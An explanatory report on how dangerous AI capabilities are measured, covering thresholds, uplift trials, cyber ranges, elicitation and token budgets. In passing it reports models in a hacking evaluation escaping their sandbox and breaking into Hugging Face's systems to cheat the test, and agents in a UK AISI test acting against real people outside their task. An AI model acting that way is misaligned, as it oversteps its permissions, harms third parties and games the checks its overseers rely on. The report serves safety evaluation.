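# Which dangerous AI capabilities can be measured, and which to use as early warnings

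## What does it mean to measure a dangerous AI capability?

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do, or help a person do, that could contribute to very large harm. Common examples are guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, breaking into the computers that run a power grid, and doing research that leads to more capable AI. AI companies, government institutes and independent evaluators test new models for such capabilities, and companies use the results when deciding how closely to guard a model. The capabilities differ greatly in measurability, which means how quickly, cheaply, safely and reliably one can tell whether a capability has reached a given level. For example, a computer can automatically grade a model's answers to a thousand chemistry questions, but testing whether the same model helps people do laboratory work requires recruiting participants and finding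 a laboratory.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a model's capability as dangerous when it weakens some obstacle on a credible path to harm. The guide compares that path to a ladder. Everyone starts with some rungs, such as money, training, materials or staff, and the model can add a few more. A model that explains uranium enrichment barely helps a hobbyist, who still has no centrifuges, but the same explanation may help a state with its own nuclear engineers. An evaluator therefore has to specify what task the model performs, who is using it, and what harm they could do with it.

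### Thresholds and if-then commitments

A threshold, sometimes called a tripwire, is a level of capability, set in advance, that calls for stronger safeguards. Thresholds matter mostly as part of a promise that if a model has capability X, the developer will delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives an example. Suppose a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from extracting that advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even keep the model.

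Such a promise is appealing partly because people can agree to it while disagreeing about how soon the danger will come. Those who expect it soon get safeguards soon, and those who doubt it will ever come expect to pay for little beyond the testing.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky proposed thresholds only for capabilities that might arrive fairly soon and could plausibly cause enormous damage. As a rough guide, he looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. He also required that the safeguards be hard to put in place. Measurement matters most when protection is expensive or takes years to prepare, because a developer can install a quick, cheap safeguard as soon as the risk looks faintly plausible, without needing a precise threshold.

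Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own by the end of 2024. At least one company has since loosened its promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates Anthropic's own plans from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

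### Four kinds of evidence

An if-then commitment works only if someone can tell whether its condition has been met. To find out, evaluators use question sets, agent tasks, uplift trials and observation of real use, listed here from the least direct evidence of danger to the most direct.

In a question set, the model answers written questions and a person or a program marks the answers. The UK government's AI Security Institute has given models biology and chemistry tests of this kind, and CSIS reports that by 2025 leading models were beating expert baselines on them. Question sets are quick and easy to repeat, but they give only indirect evidence of danger, because a model that answers a question about growing a virus has not helped anyone grow one.

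In an agent task, evaluators give the model tools, such as a command line and a network to explore, and a goal whose completion they can check, then leave it to work. The same institute sets models hacking tasks of increasing length, and in May 2026 it reported that the length of task they could complete on their own was doubling every few months. Hacking tests can come very close to real attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and then broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help them cheat on the test.

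Many dangers involve a person as well as a model, and for these the useful quantity is uplift, which is how much better people do with the AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. An uplift trial measures this by comparing people who are given the AI system with a control group who are not. In one such trial, 153 participants attempted laboratory work in several stages, and access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many completed it. In a separate study of written work, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Both experiments concern biology and novices, and the difference between their results is a reason not to assume that people who can write a feasible protocol can also carry it out in a laboratory.

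Trials of this sort nearly always use a proxy task, a safe or cheap task that stands in for the dangerous or expensive one. Only observing real use avoids the need for a proxy. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described people misusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026, and tried to judge how much AI had added to the speed, scale and depth of the harm. Such cases have no control group, so the judgement depends on a guess at what the same attackers would have managed without AI. It also covers only the misuse that somebody noticed.

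A lack of reports can also be evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. One reason was that the public had been using the model for months and nobody had credibly reported it automating a dangerous field of science.

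### Ruling a capability out, and ruling it in

Most tests in use are much easier than causing the harm they concern, but an evaluator can still use them to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Anyone able to coach a novice through making a pathogen could also answer textbook questions about it, so a model that fails those questions almost certainly cannot do the coaching. Passing does not show that a model can do it, because plenty of people could pass a virology exam and be useless in a laboratory. A pass means only that this test cannot rule the capability out.

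A model's failure on a test is good evidence that it lacks a capability only if the testers tried hard to elicit it. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, through prompts, tools, further training and ample computing power. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers got from a model and what a determined user could get. The gap can have mundane causes. Anthropic (2026) admits in its policy changelog that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models to be low.

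A pass can also be misleading, because the model may be repeating solutions to similar problems it saw during training. Test designers therefore try to keep their questions off the public web. To allow for error, a developer can introduce the safeguards when tests suggest that a capability is near, rather than waiting until it is clearly present.

The bigger difficulty is that easy tests become saturated, which means leading models score so high that the results can no longer be used to tell them apart or rule out a dangerous capability. This has already happened to much of Anthropic's testing. In its February 2026 risk report, the company had to rely mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research because, as METR noted, the model had saturated most of the relevant tests. Anthropic wrote the same month that "confidently ruling out this threshold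 is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. By August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's clearest evaluations no longer registered gains in capability.

### The limit evaluation

Karnofsky responded to saturation by first describing the hardest test of a capability that anyone could in principle run, the one closest to the real danger. He called this a limit evaluation.

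For biological weapons, the ideal experiment would give determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise some money, time, basic equipment and the AI model, and tell them to make and release a weapon. It would measure how many succeed and whether they do better than a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so a limit evaluation keeps as much of it as safety allows, for instance by using a pathogen that does not spread among humans but poses similar problems in the laboratory.

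Karnofsky cited the Nth Country Experiment as a precedent. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon with basic support and no access to classified information. The laboratory wanted to judge how easily other countries might do the same. For hacking, Karnofsky suggested giving a model to operators as skilled as those in a middling state programme. They would attempt attacks that only the best intelligence services have managed, against organisations that had agreed to be targets, and then disclose how they got in.

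Such tests are slow and expensive, so a developer would not run one for every model. Describing a limit evaluation is useful even if nobody runs it, because a team can then work out what a model would need to be able to do to pass and design a cheaper test for that. If a model fails the cheaper test, the team can skip the limit evaluation. The limit evaluation remains a backstop in case capabilities jump and every cheaper test saturates at once.

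Passing a limit evaluation would still not prove that a model is dangerous, since a controlled test differs from real-world conditions. Karnofsky thinks the developer would by then have no practical way left to find out, and should therefore assume a strong possibility that the capability is present and accept the burden of the safeguards. Because the result can't settle the question, the developer has to decide in advance how to treat a model that passes.

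### Evidence that comes in time

Strong safeguards can take a long time to build, so evidence needs to be early as well as good. A leading indicator is a measurement that changes long enough before a danger arrives to leave time to act. A lagging indicator confirms something that has already happened. Even convincing reports of real misuse are lagging indicators, because they come after someone has done what the safeguards were meant to prevent.

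Measures of overall AI progress have the same problem. A capabilities index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into a single score. But benchmarks test finished models, so, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out, scores that rise faster reflect research that has already been done. In its share prospectus of 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before. In May, METR had urged the company to report earlier signs, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency (how much computing a given result requires) and spending on the inputs to AI research.

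Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the danger. Proof that AI has sped up AI research is a lagging indicator of that speedup, but it might be a leading indicator of danger from robots or weapons, if those fields speed up afterwards.

### One field watched on behalf of four

Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Its four examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic says that for now its evaluations will cover only AI R&D, the research and engineering that makes AI systems more capable. It says this field probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is "more tractable to assess" than the others, and that faster AI research could by itself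 bring on the other threats very quickly. The text dates from July 2026 (version 3.4), and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

The criteria for meeting the threshold reflect the same choice. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Neither criterion covers the other three fields. A model that transformed robotics research without changing AI research would fit Anthropic's description of the danger but meet neither criterion.

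Although this capability can be measured, measurements alone have not settled whether it has reached the threshold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors it had determined that the threshold was met. Zinner reported that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on its observations of current ones.

Anthropic has called AI research its "early proxy" for automated research in general, and Karnofsky used it similarly in 2024. METR thought that the proxy was probably sound, but that Anthropic should argue explicitly that AI research will become dangerous before other fields do, ideally with evidence comparing how far automation has progressed in each.

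## What makes some capabilities easier to measure than others?

Anthropic monitors AI research as a stand-in for energy, robotics and weapons development, partly because it finds AI research easier to assess. Six properties explain most of the difference in how easily such fields can be assessed: how long an experiment takes, whether a computer can check the result, how much of the work is digital, how closely a safe proxy task resembles the real one, whether evaluators have human results and past cases for comparison, and whether people are already doing the work and producing data. Computer-checked mathematics is the easiest case because a program can verify every step of a proof without human judgment.

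### Speed, automatic checking and digital work

Capabilities are easier to measure when each attempt is short. A model that succeeds on one attempt may fail on the next, so evaluators need many attempts to estimate its success rate. If each attempt takes ten minutes, they can run hundreds overnight and repeat them all if the instructions turn out to be ambiguous. They probably couldn't redo a laboratory test with the same flaw if each attempt took two months.

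Slow results also go out of date. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that large studies with human participants can take months, while leading models change from week to week. They suggest using completed trials to estimate how uplift rises with benchmark scores, then using that relationship to predict each new model's uplift. Evaluators would repeat the trial only as a spot check, or when the prediction crossed a preset limit. This could save a lot of time, but it depends on past trials, and fields with slow experiments have few of them.

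Capabilities are easier to measure when a program can check the results, because human judges are slow and expensive, and they may disagree. In a hacking test, a program can check whether the model obtained a particular piece of protected data, whereas a laboratory protocol has to be read by experts, and nobody can be sure it works until someone carries it out. However, a model can sometimes pass an automatic check without doing the task, which is what OpenAI's models were trying to do when they broke into Hugging Face. Automatic checks also suit some parts of a job better than others. For example, a program can measure whether new code trains a model faster, but not whether the research question was worth the effort.

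Developers can use the same checks to train models by rewarding the attempts that pass, so the skills that are easiest to measure may also be among the first to improve. In early 2025 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy predicted that AI systems would be better at AI research than at other kinds of research, citing fast feedback, little physical work and plentiful training data. The first two also make AI research easier to test.

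When work is digital, evaluators can copy the test environment, reset it after each attempt and run a hundred copies at once. In a laboratory, every further attempt needs its own bench space, materials and staff. Digital work can still be slow, since training a large model to test one research idea can take weeks.

Digital tests aren't automatically safe either. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute had given the agents internet access so they would have a real attacker's tools. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and introduced live monitoring. It resumed most of its testing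 around 1 October. Evaluators who want a more realistic digital test may therefore have to accept a greater risk of escape or spend more on containment.

### How well a safe task stands in for a dangerous one

Evaluators who use a proxy task have to argue that its results carry over to the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues want them to support that argument with data. Researchers would describe many tasks along the same dimensions, calculate how similar they are, and test how well performance on the proxy predicts performance on similar safe tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as a possible minimum, that the proxy should account for more than a quarter of the variation in performance on those tasks (an R² above 0.25 on new data). That is a lenient standard, and evaluators would still have to extrapolate from the safe tasks to the dangerous one.

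Proxies are especially misleading when they cover only the easier parts of a job. Suppose a plan has four stages, and someone has a 90% chance of getting through each of the first three but only a 10% chance of getting through the fourth. Their chance of completing the plan is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7%. An AI system that made success certain in the first three stages would increase their chance of completing the plan to only 10%. A system that helped only with the fourth stage, raising the chance of success there to 50%, would increase it to about 36%. An evaluator who tested only the first three stages would see a big improvement from the first system and none from the second.

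Most existing tests for biological misuse cover the stages that depend on information, while the hardest stages are physical or depend on practical skill, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for thresholds that all AI companies could share. By contrast, when Open Philanthropy offered to fund new tests, it preferred tasks on which a whole route to catastrophe depends, ideally ones that human professionals already do.

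In some fields, evaluators can test a capability on real tasks, with little need for a proxy. An AI company can give a model a real research task from the company's backlog, because doing the task once, under supervision, harms nobody. The danger comes from doing such work much faster and at scale. To test hacking, evaluators can have a model try to hack real software on a network they own.

### Comparisons, records and live data

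A score is hard to interpret without a human result to compare it with. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, measures short, self-contained hacking tasks by how long they take human experts. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It uses these times to work out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task that models could complete at this success rate had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months.

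AISI most needed a human baseline for its longest tasks, but it had few human timings for them. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without the token limit, recent models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate the length of task they could complete. It therefore kept the limit, knowing that this understated their abilities.

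Predictions about some capabilities can also be checked against records of real events. If an evaluator predicts that a model will make a crime more common, and police, insurers and victims already count that crime, others can later check whether the prediction was right. Ongoing activities also produce data without an experiment, under conditions that no test designer would have thought to include. Companies that defend computer networks see attacks every day, and AI companies can see how their own researchers use models, although outsiders mostly cannot. Evaluators hope never to have such data on a biological catastrophe.

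### The expected-harm formula

Anterola and colleagues use expected harm as a common unit for risks from misuse. For each route by which someone might cause harm, they calculate

**expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success**

In a made-up example, criminals attempt a certain fraud 1,000 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage with each success, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises by $40 million to $60 million. An analyst would do the same for every route to harm and add up the differences. Anterola and colleagues then adjust the total for who can use the model. Restricted access lowers it, and freely downloadable weights can raise it above the figure for ordinary public access because users can remove the safeguards.

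For cyberattacks, analysts can use data to check and correct their estimates of all three terms. Victim surveys and crime reports give some idea of the number of attempts. In 2024, for example, the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Breach reports and tests on simulated networks help analysts estimate the chance of success, and companies publish figures on what breaches cost them.

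For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues argue that none of the three can be observed. The number of sophisticated attempts is effectively zero, nobody has seen one succeed from beginning to end, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Specialists can still estimate each stage and say how unsure they are, but there is no record to check their estimates against.

The contrast is sound, but the cyber estimate is weaker than the contrast suggests. The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Its authors then chose values for ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, rather than measuring attempts, success rates and damage separately. They also chose the adjustments for different kinds of access themselves. Their headline estimate is that public access to a model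 as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. This figure scales with the starting estimate, so the confidence interval alone would give a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion.

The estimate also leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from common, low-skill crime such as phishing, where defensive AI is probably most mature. If defenders prevented three quarters of that harm, the total would fall to about $31 billion. Anterola and colleagues make only one strong claim about the size of the added harm, which is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year. That claim holds across the whole interval. Better data could narrow the cyber estimate considerably, but most of that work hasn't been done.

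### Hacking a simulated network

The best public evidence on the chance of success comes from simulated networks, which evaluators call cyber ranges. AISI built one called The Last Ones, which imitates a small company's network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes a 32-step attack across four network sections and about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack alone.

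AISI counts both the steps a model completes and how often it reaches the end. Anterola and colleagues collected the results for runs with a budget of 100 million tokens. The last column below shows the range of true success rates compatible with each count, at 95% confidence.

| Model | Released | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
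| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Progress was fast, but ten runs is a small sample. Anterola and colleagues put the success rate of Opus 4.6 below 5%, though ten failures in a row are compatible with a rate of up to 31%. The rise from no completions for Opus 4.6 to six for Mythos Preview is very unlikely to be luck, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much in only about one in a hundred comparisons. They would differ by at least as much as GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview did in about one in six, so we can't tell from these runs which of those two was better.

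The counts vary with the source and the model version. AISI reported three completions out of ten for GPT-5.5, while Anterola and colleagues used a figure of two from OpenAI's documentation. An earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six. The later version also completed AISI's other network, an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

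Measured performance also depends on the token budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the AISI paper that introduced both networks, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor, and the researchers did not find a plateau. A model that never finishes on 100 million tokens might therefore finish on more. Anterola and colleagues conclude that any threshold based on this test must specify the budget.

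AISI responded to the improvement by building harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Zero Energy had many of the protections that experts recommend and, unlike earlier networks, no route planted for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models solved the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

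*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test network "to hold for a lot longer". Because both models already succeed every time they finish, their results differ only in speed and cost. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

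The security firm Irregular runs harder tests, which give models current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 30% of the medium ones, against 15%. Because these tests use real products, it also takes less argument to show that the results apply outside the test.

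### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones has no defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines, but no human or AI responds to incidents. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further differences from a real company. AISI had to turn off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that hacking tests include active defenders, which AISI has said it is working on.

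These gaps mostly make the test easier than a real attack, but others could make it harder. The small, tidy network has no cloud services, real users or half-forgotten old systems like those in large organisations, and attackers might exploit any of these. However, greater size alone seems to hinder the models. *RangeFactory* (2026) presents a method for producing simulated networks in bulk and compares small and large versions of the same networks. Success fell by about ten percentage points on the large ones.

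AISI also tested the models without human help. It thinks better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results, but it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Measuring that would require an uplift trial, which would lose much of the speed that makes hacking easy to test.

### How many attempts are enough?

Small differences in success rates take many attempts to detect, and rare successes take more still. By convention, researchers planning an uplift trial often aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there, and for 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. If the success rates are p₁ without AI and p₂ with it, each group needs roughly

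**7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

participants, where 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance. To detect a rise from 20% to 40%, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04, or about 80 people in each group. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, it is 7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430. AI doubles the success rate in both cases, but the second study has to be more than five times as large because it has so few successes to count. The laboratory trial with 153 participants was roughly the size of the smaller study.

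Vaccaro and colleagues think that 80% power is too low for studies of dangerous capabilities, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend at least 95%, which would raise the two figures to about 130 and 715 per group. They also warn against treating a statistically insignificant result as proof of safety. Researchers who want to claim that a model adds little should decide beforehand how much uplift would matter, then test whether the true effect is smaller.

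The same arithmetic applies when evaluators compare two models on a computer, with attempts in place of participants. The larger study needs 860 attempts. If each takes ten minutes, one machine can finish them in six days, and a hundred machines can finish in an hour and a half. Longer tests are affordable too. AISI put the price of a full run on the 32-step network at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 860 runs would cost about $73,000 with Opus 4.6 or $1,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

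If each attempt takes one participant eight weeks, and the laboratory has room for 20 people at a time, the smaller study of 160 participants would take eight rounds, or well over a year. The larger one would take 43 rounds, or more than six and a half years, and the model would be long out of date by the end. Researchers could instead recruit fewer people and detect only large effects, or choose an easier task at which more people succeed. The easier task needs a smaller sample, but it is a poorer proxy for the real danger.

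Running a model 860 times on one network gives a precise success rate for that network but little information about the model's success on others. *RangeFactory* partly solves this by placing 287 different chains of attack in four settings each, which makes 1,148 working networks. The four networks built from each chain have a lot in common, so the set is less varied than its size suggests, but nobody could run anywhere near that many laboratory trials.

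### Four fields compared

The table below gives rough ratings of how easily evaluators can measure progress in the four fields that matter most in the rest of the discussion. The ratings don't reflect how advanced AI already is in each field.

| Property | AI research | Cyberattacks | Biological misuse | Robotics research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per experiment | Fair: hours for small experiments, weeks for large training runs | Good: minutes to days | Poor: weeks or months of laboratory work | Fair in simulation, poor with physical machines |
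| Automatic checking | Good for code and training results, poor for research judgement | Good: the model reaches the target or it does not | Good for written questions, poor for practical work | Fair: sensors can check simple tasks, but not the value of a new design |
| Resemblance of safe tasks to the real one | Good: real research tasks can serve as tests | Fair: realistic networks, but few active defenders | Poor: safe tasks leave out the most dangerous stages | Fair: real tasks are often safe, but simulations differ from the physical world |
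| Human baselines and historical record | Fair: evaluators can time experts, but automated research has little history | Good: timed experts and decades of incidents | Poor: experts can sit the same tests, but there are almost no attacks to study | Fair: people can do the same tasks, but research speed is hard to compare |
| Digital work | Good: nearly all of it | Good: nearly all of it | Poor: mainly the planning | Fair: design and simulation, but not building or physical testing |
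| Activity already producing data | Good, but mostly inside AI companies | Good, though many victims do not report attacks | Poor: plenty of legitimate biology, almost no observed misuse | Fair: working robots produce data, but little of it concerns the pace of research |

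## What does it cost to find out what a model can do?

Even when testing is quick, a score describes a model working with particular instructions, tools and computing power, and it may change if testers change any of these. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability is a claim about one test set-up unless it explains how testers elicited that ability. According to the audit, METR found in 2024 that elicitation made much more difference than the model version on some agent tasks.

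### From a first prompt to a model that does not refuse

Elicitation usually starts with the prompt. Testers try a few examples, read what the model wrote and fix whatever went wrong, such as an ambiguous instruction. They may also ask the model to plan before it acts. This takes little computing, but it uses up test questions, because tuning a prompt on the same questions used for the final score makes that score too high. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends exploring with two to five questions. As a rule of thumb, testers then use 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keep 20–30% unseen for the final score. In one AISI set of 71 short hacking tasks, this split would leave only 14 to 21 for the final score.

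The next step is to add tools and a scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. A scaffold can also have the model summarise its earlier work when its context window fills up, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's plans. Building one takes skilled engineers, and their mistakes lower the model's score. AISI researchers warned in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that software bugs can make a task unsolvable. They also warned that a pass rate alone doesn't show how many more tasks a model would solve with better engineering, so somebody has to read the records of failed attempts.

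Testers can also let the model work for longer or try again. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that a hacking attempt with a budget of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and under $60 at most. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 rounds of action and response on its own tasks, and paid under $1 for easier tasks, up to $20 for most of the harder ones and close to $100 for a few. Single attempts are cheap, but at $10 each, five attempts at all 71 of AISI's short tasks would cost $3,550. Testers pay again for every model and set-up they want to compare.

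Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on tasks like the ones being tested, so testers who want to know what such a user could achieve have to do the same. They also need a "helpful-only" version, which has not learned to refuse dangerous requests, because otherwise they may mistake a refusal for inability. If the weights are private, only the developer can supply this version. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy warned that outside evaluators already had trouble getting access and that tighter security would make access harder to get.

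Testing a model in a specialised field also requires someone who knows what to ask and can judge the answers. A virologist may notice that a failed protocol needs only one correction to work, which a software engineer would miss.

Staff time is harder to price than computing. Open Philanthropy listed how to measure human effort on prompts and scaffolds as an open research question. It expected its grants for better tests and evaluation research to range from $200,000 to $5 million, over six months to two years. A team at AISI spent two months standardising how the institute runs elicitation experiments, according to its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*.

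How far testers should go to find out what a model can do depends on whose abilities they want to match. The EU's code of practice asks AI companies to match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the code as its standard. Matching a fraudster with a $20 subscription takes very different tests from matching a state intelligence service.

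### What a larger computing budget reveals

Research from 2023 expressed the elicitation gap in terms of training, suggesting that elicitation could improve a model as much as using five to twenty times the training compute. Those models were far weaker than today's, and recent work measures more directly how scores rise with the token budget.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five sets of tasks. They ran each model ten times on each task, for nearly 24,000 attempts in total. The table compares the usual token budget for each set with the budget they allowed, and gives the average gain across models.

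| Task set | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget allowed | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
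| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains in mathematics and expert knowledge varied widely between models, and the mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. The gains in software were small largely because testers already allow millions of tokens for software tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that going from one million to ten million tokens raised software scores by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the small usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or missing.

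Testing with a small token budget greatly underestimates models' hacking ability. AISI estimated that the best models could complete tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about 14 hours long with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the larger budget. If task length doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would double roughly every 2.9 months at the larger one.

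A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most relevant to serious harm. For hacking and software tasks, AISI found that when a task takes a person ten times as long, a model needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, The Last Ones, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget may understate the abilities of each generation by more than the last. However, AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, so testers can't assume that a new model has all the abilities of the old one.

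Success in AISI's hacking tests rises by a similar amount with each doubling of the budget, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before. Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This falls at first, as a larger budget allows more attempts to finish, then rises once most of the extra money goes on attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a reasonable estimate of what an attacker would pay. Testers who want to know the most a model can do have to raise the budget past that point.

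### Fifty attempts and ten failures

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt. A tester who runs ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no success at all. Yet a user who makes 50 attempts has a chance of

**1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 92%**

of succeeding at least once, and at $10 an attempt this costs $500. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* points out that when people fail a test repeatedly, they usually lack the skill, whereas a model may have the skill and show it inconsistently. What stops the user is then the cost of enough attempts. For a criminal with many possible targets, who needs to succeed against only a few, that may not be much of an obstacle.

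The 92% figure depends on each attempt having an independent 5% chance of success. If the model lacks a crucial fact, all 50 attempts may fail for the same reason. A model can also average 5% by always solving one task in twenty and never solving the others, in which case repeated attempts won't help.

The user must also be able to recognise a success. A hacker knows at once whether an attack has opened a system. Fifty laboratory protocols, each with a 5% chance of working, would include two or three that work on average, but all fifty might look convincing. Someone who picked one at random would still have a 5% chance of success, and trying all fifty in turn, at eight weeks each, would take more than seven and a half years.

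McFadyen and colleagues measured how much recognizing a correct answer matters by letting models submit several answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best answer beat the first by 9.3 points when models received no feedback, and by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was correct. When the researchers counted only a model's first or last answer instead of its best, software engineering scores didn't fall, because models that found a correct solution kept it. HealthBench scores fell the most, because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Testers who count the best of many attempts may therefore overstate what a user without an answer key could achieve.

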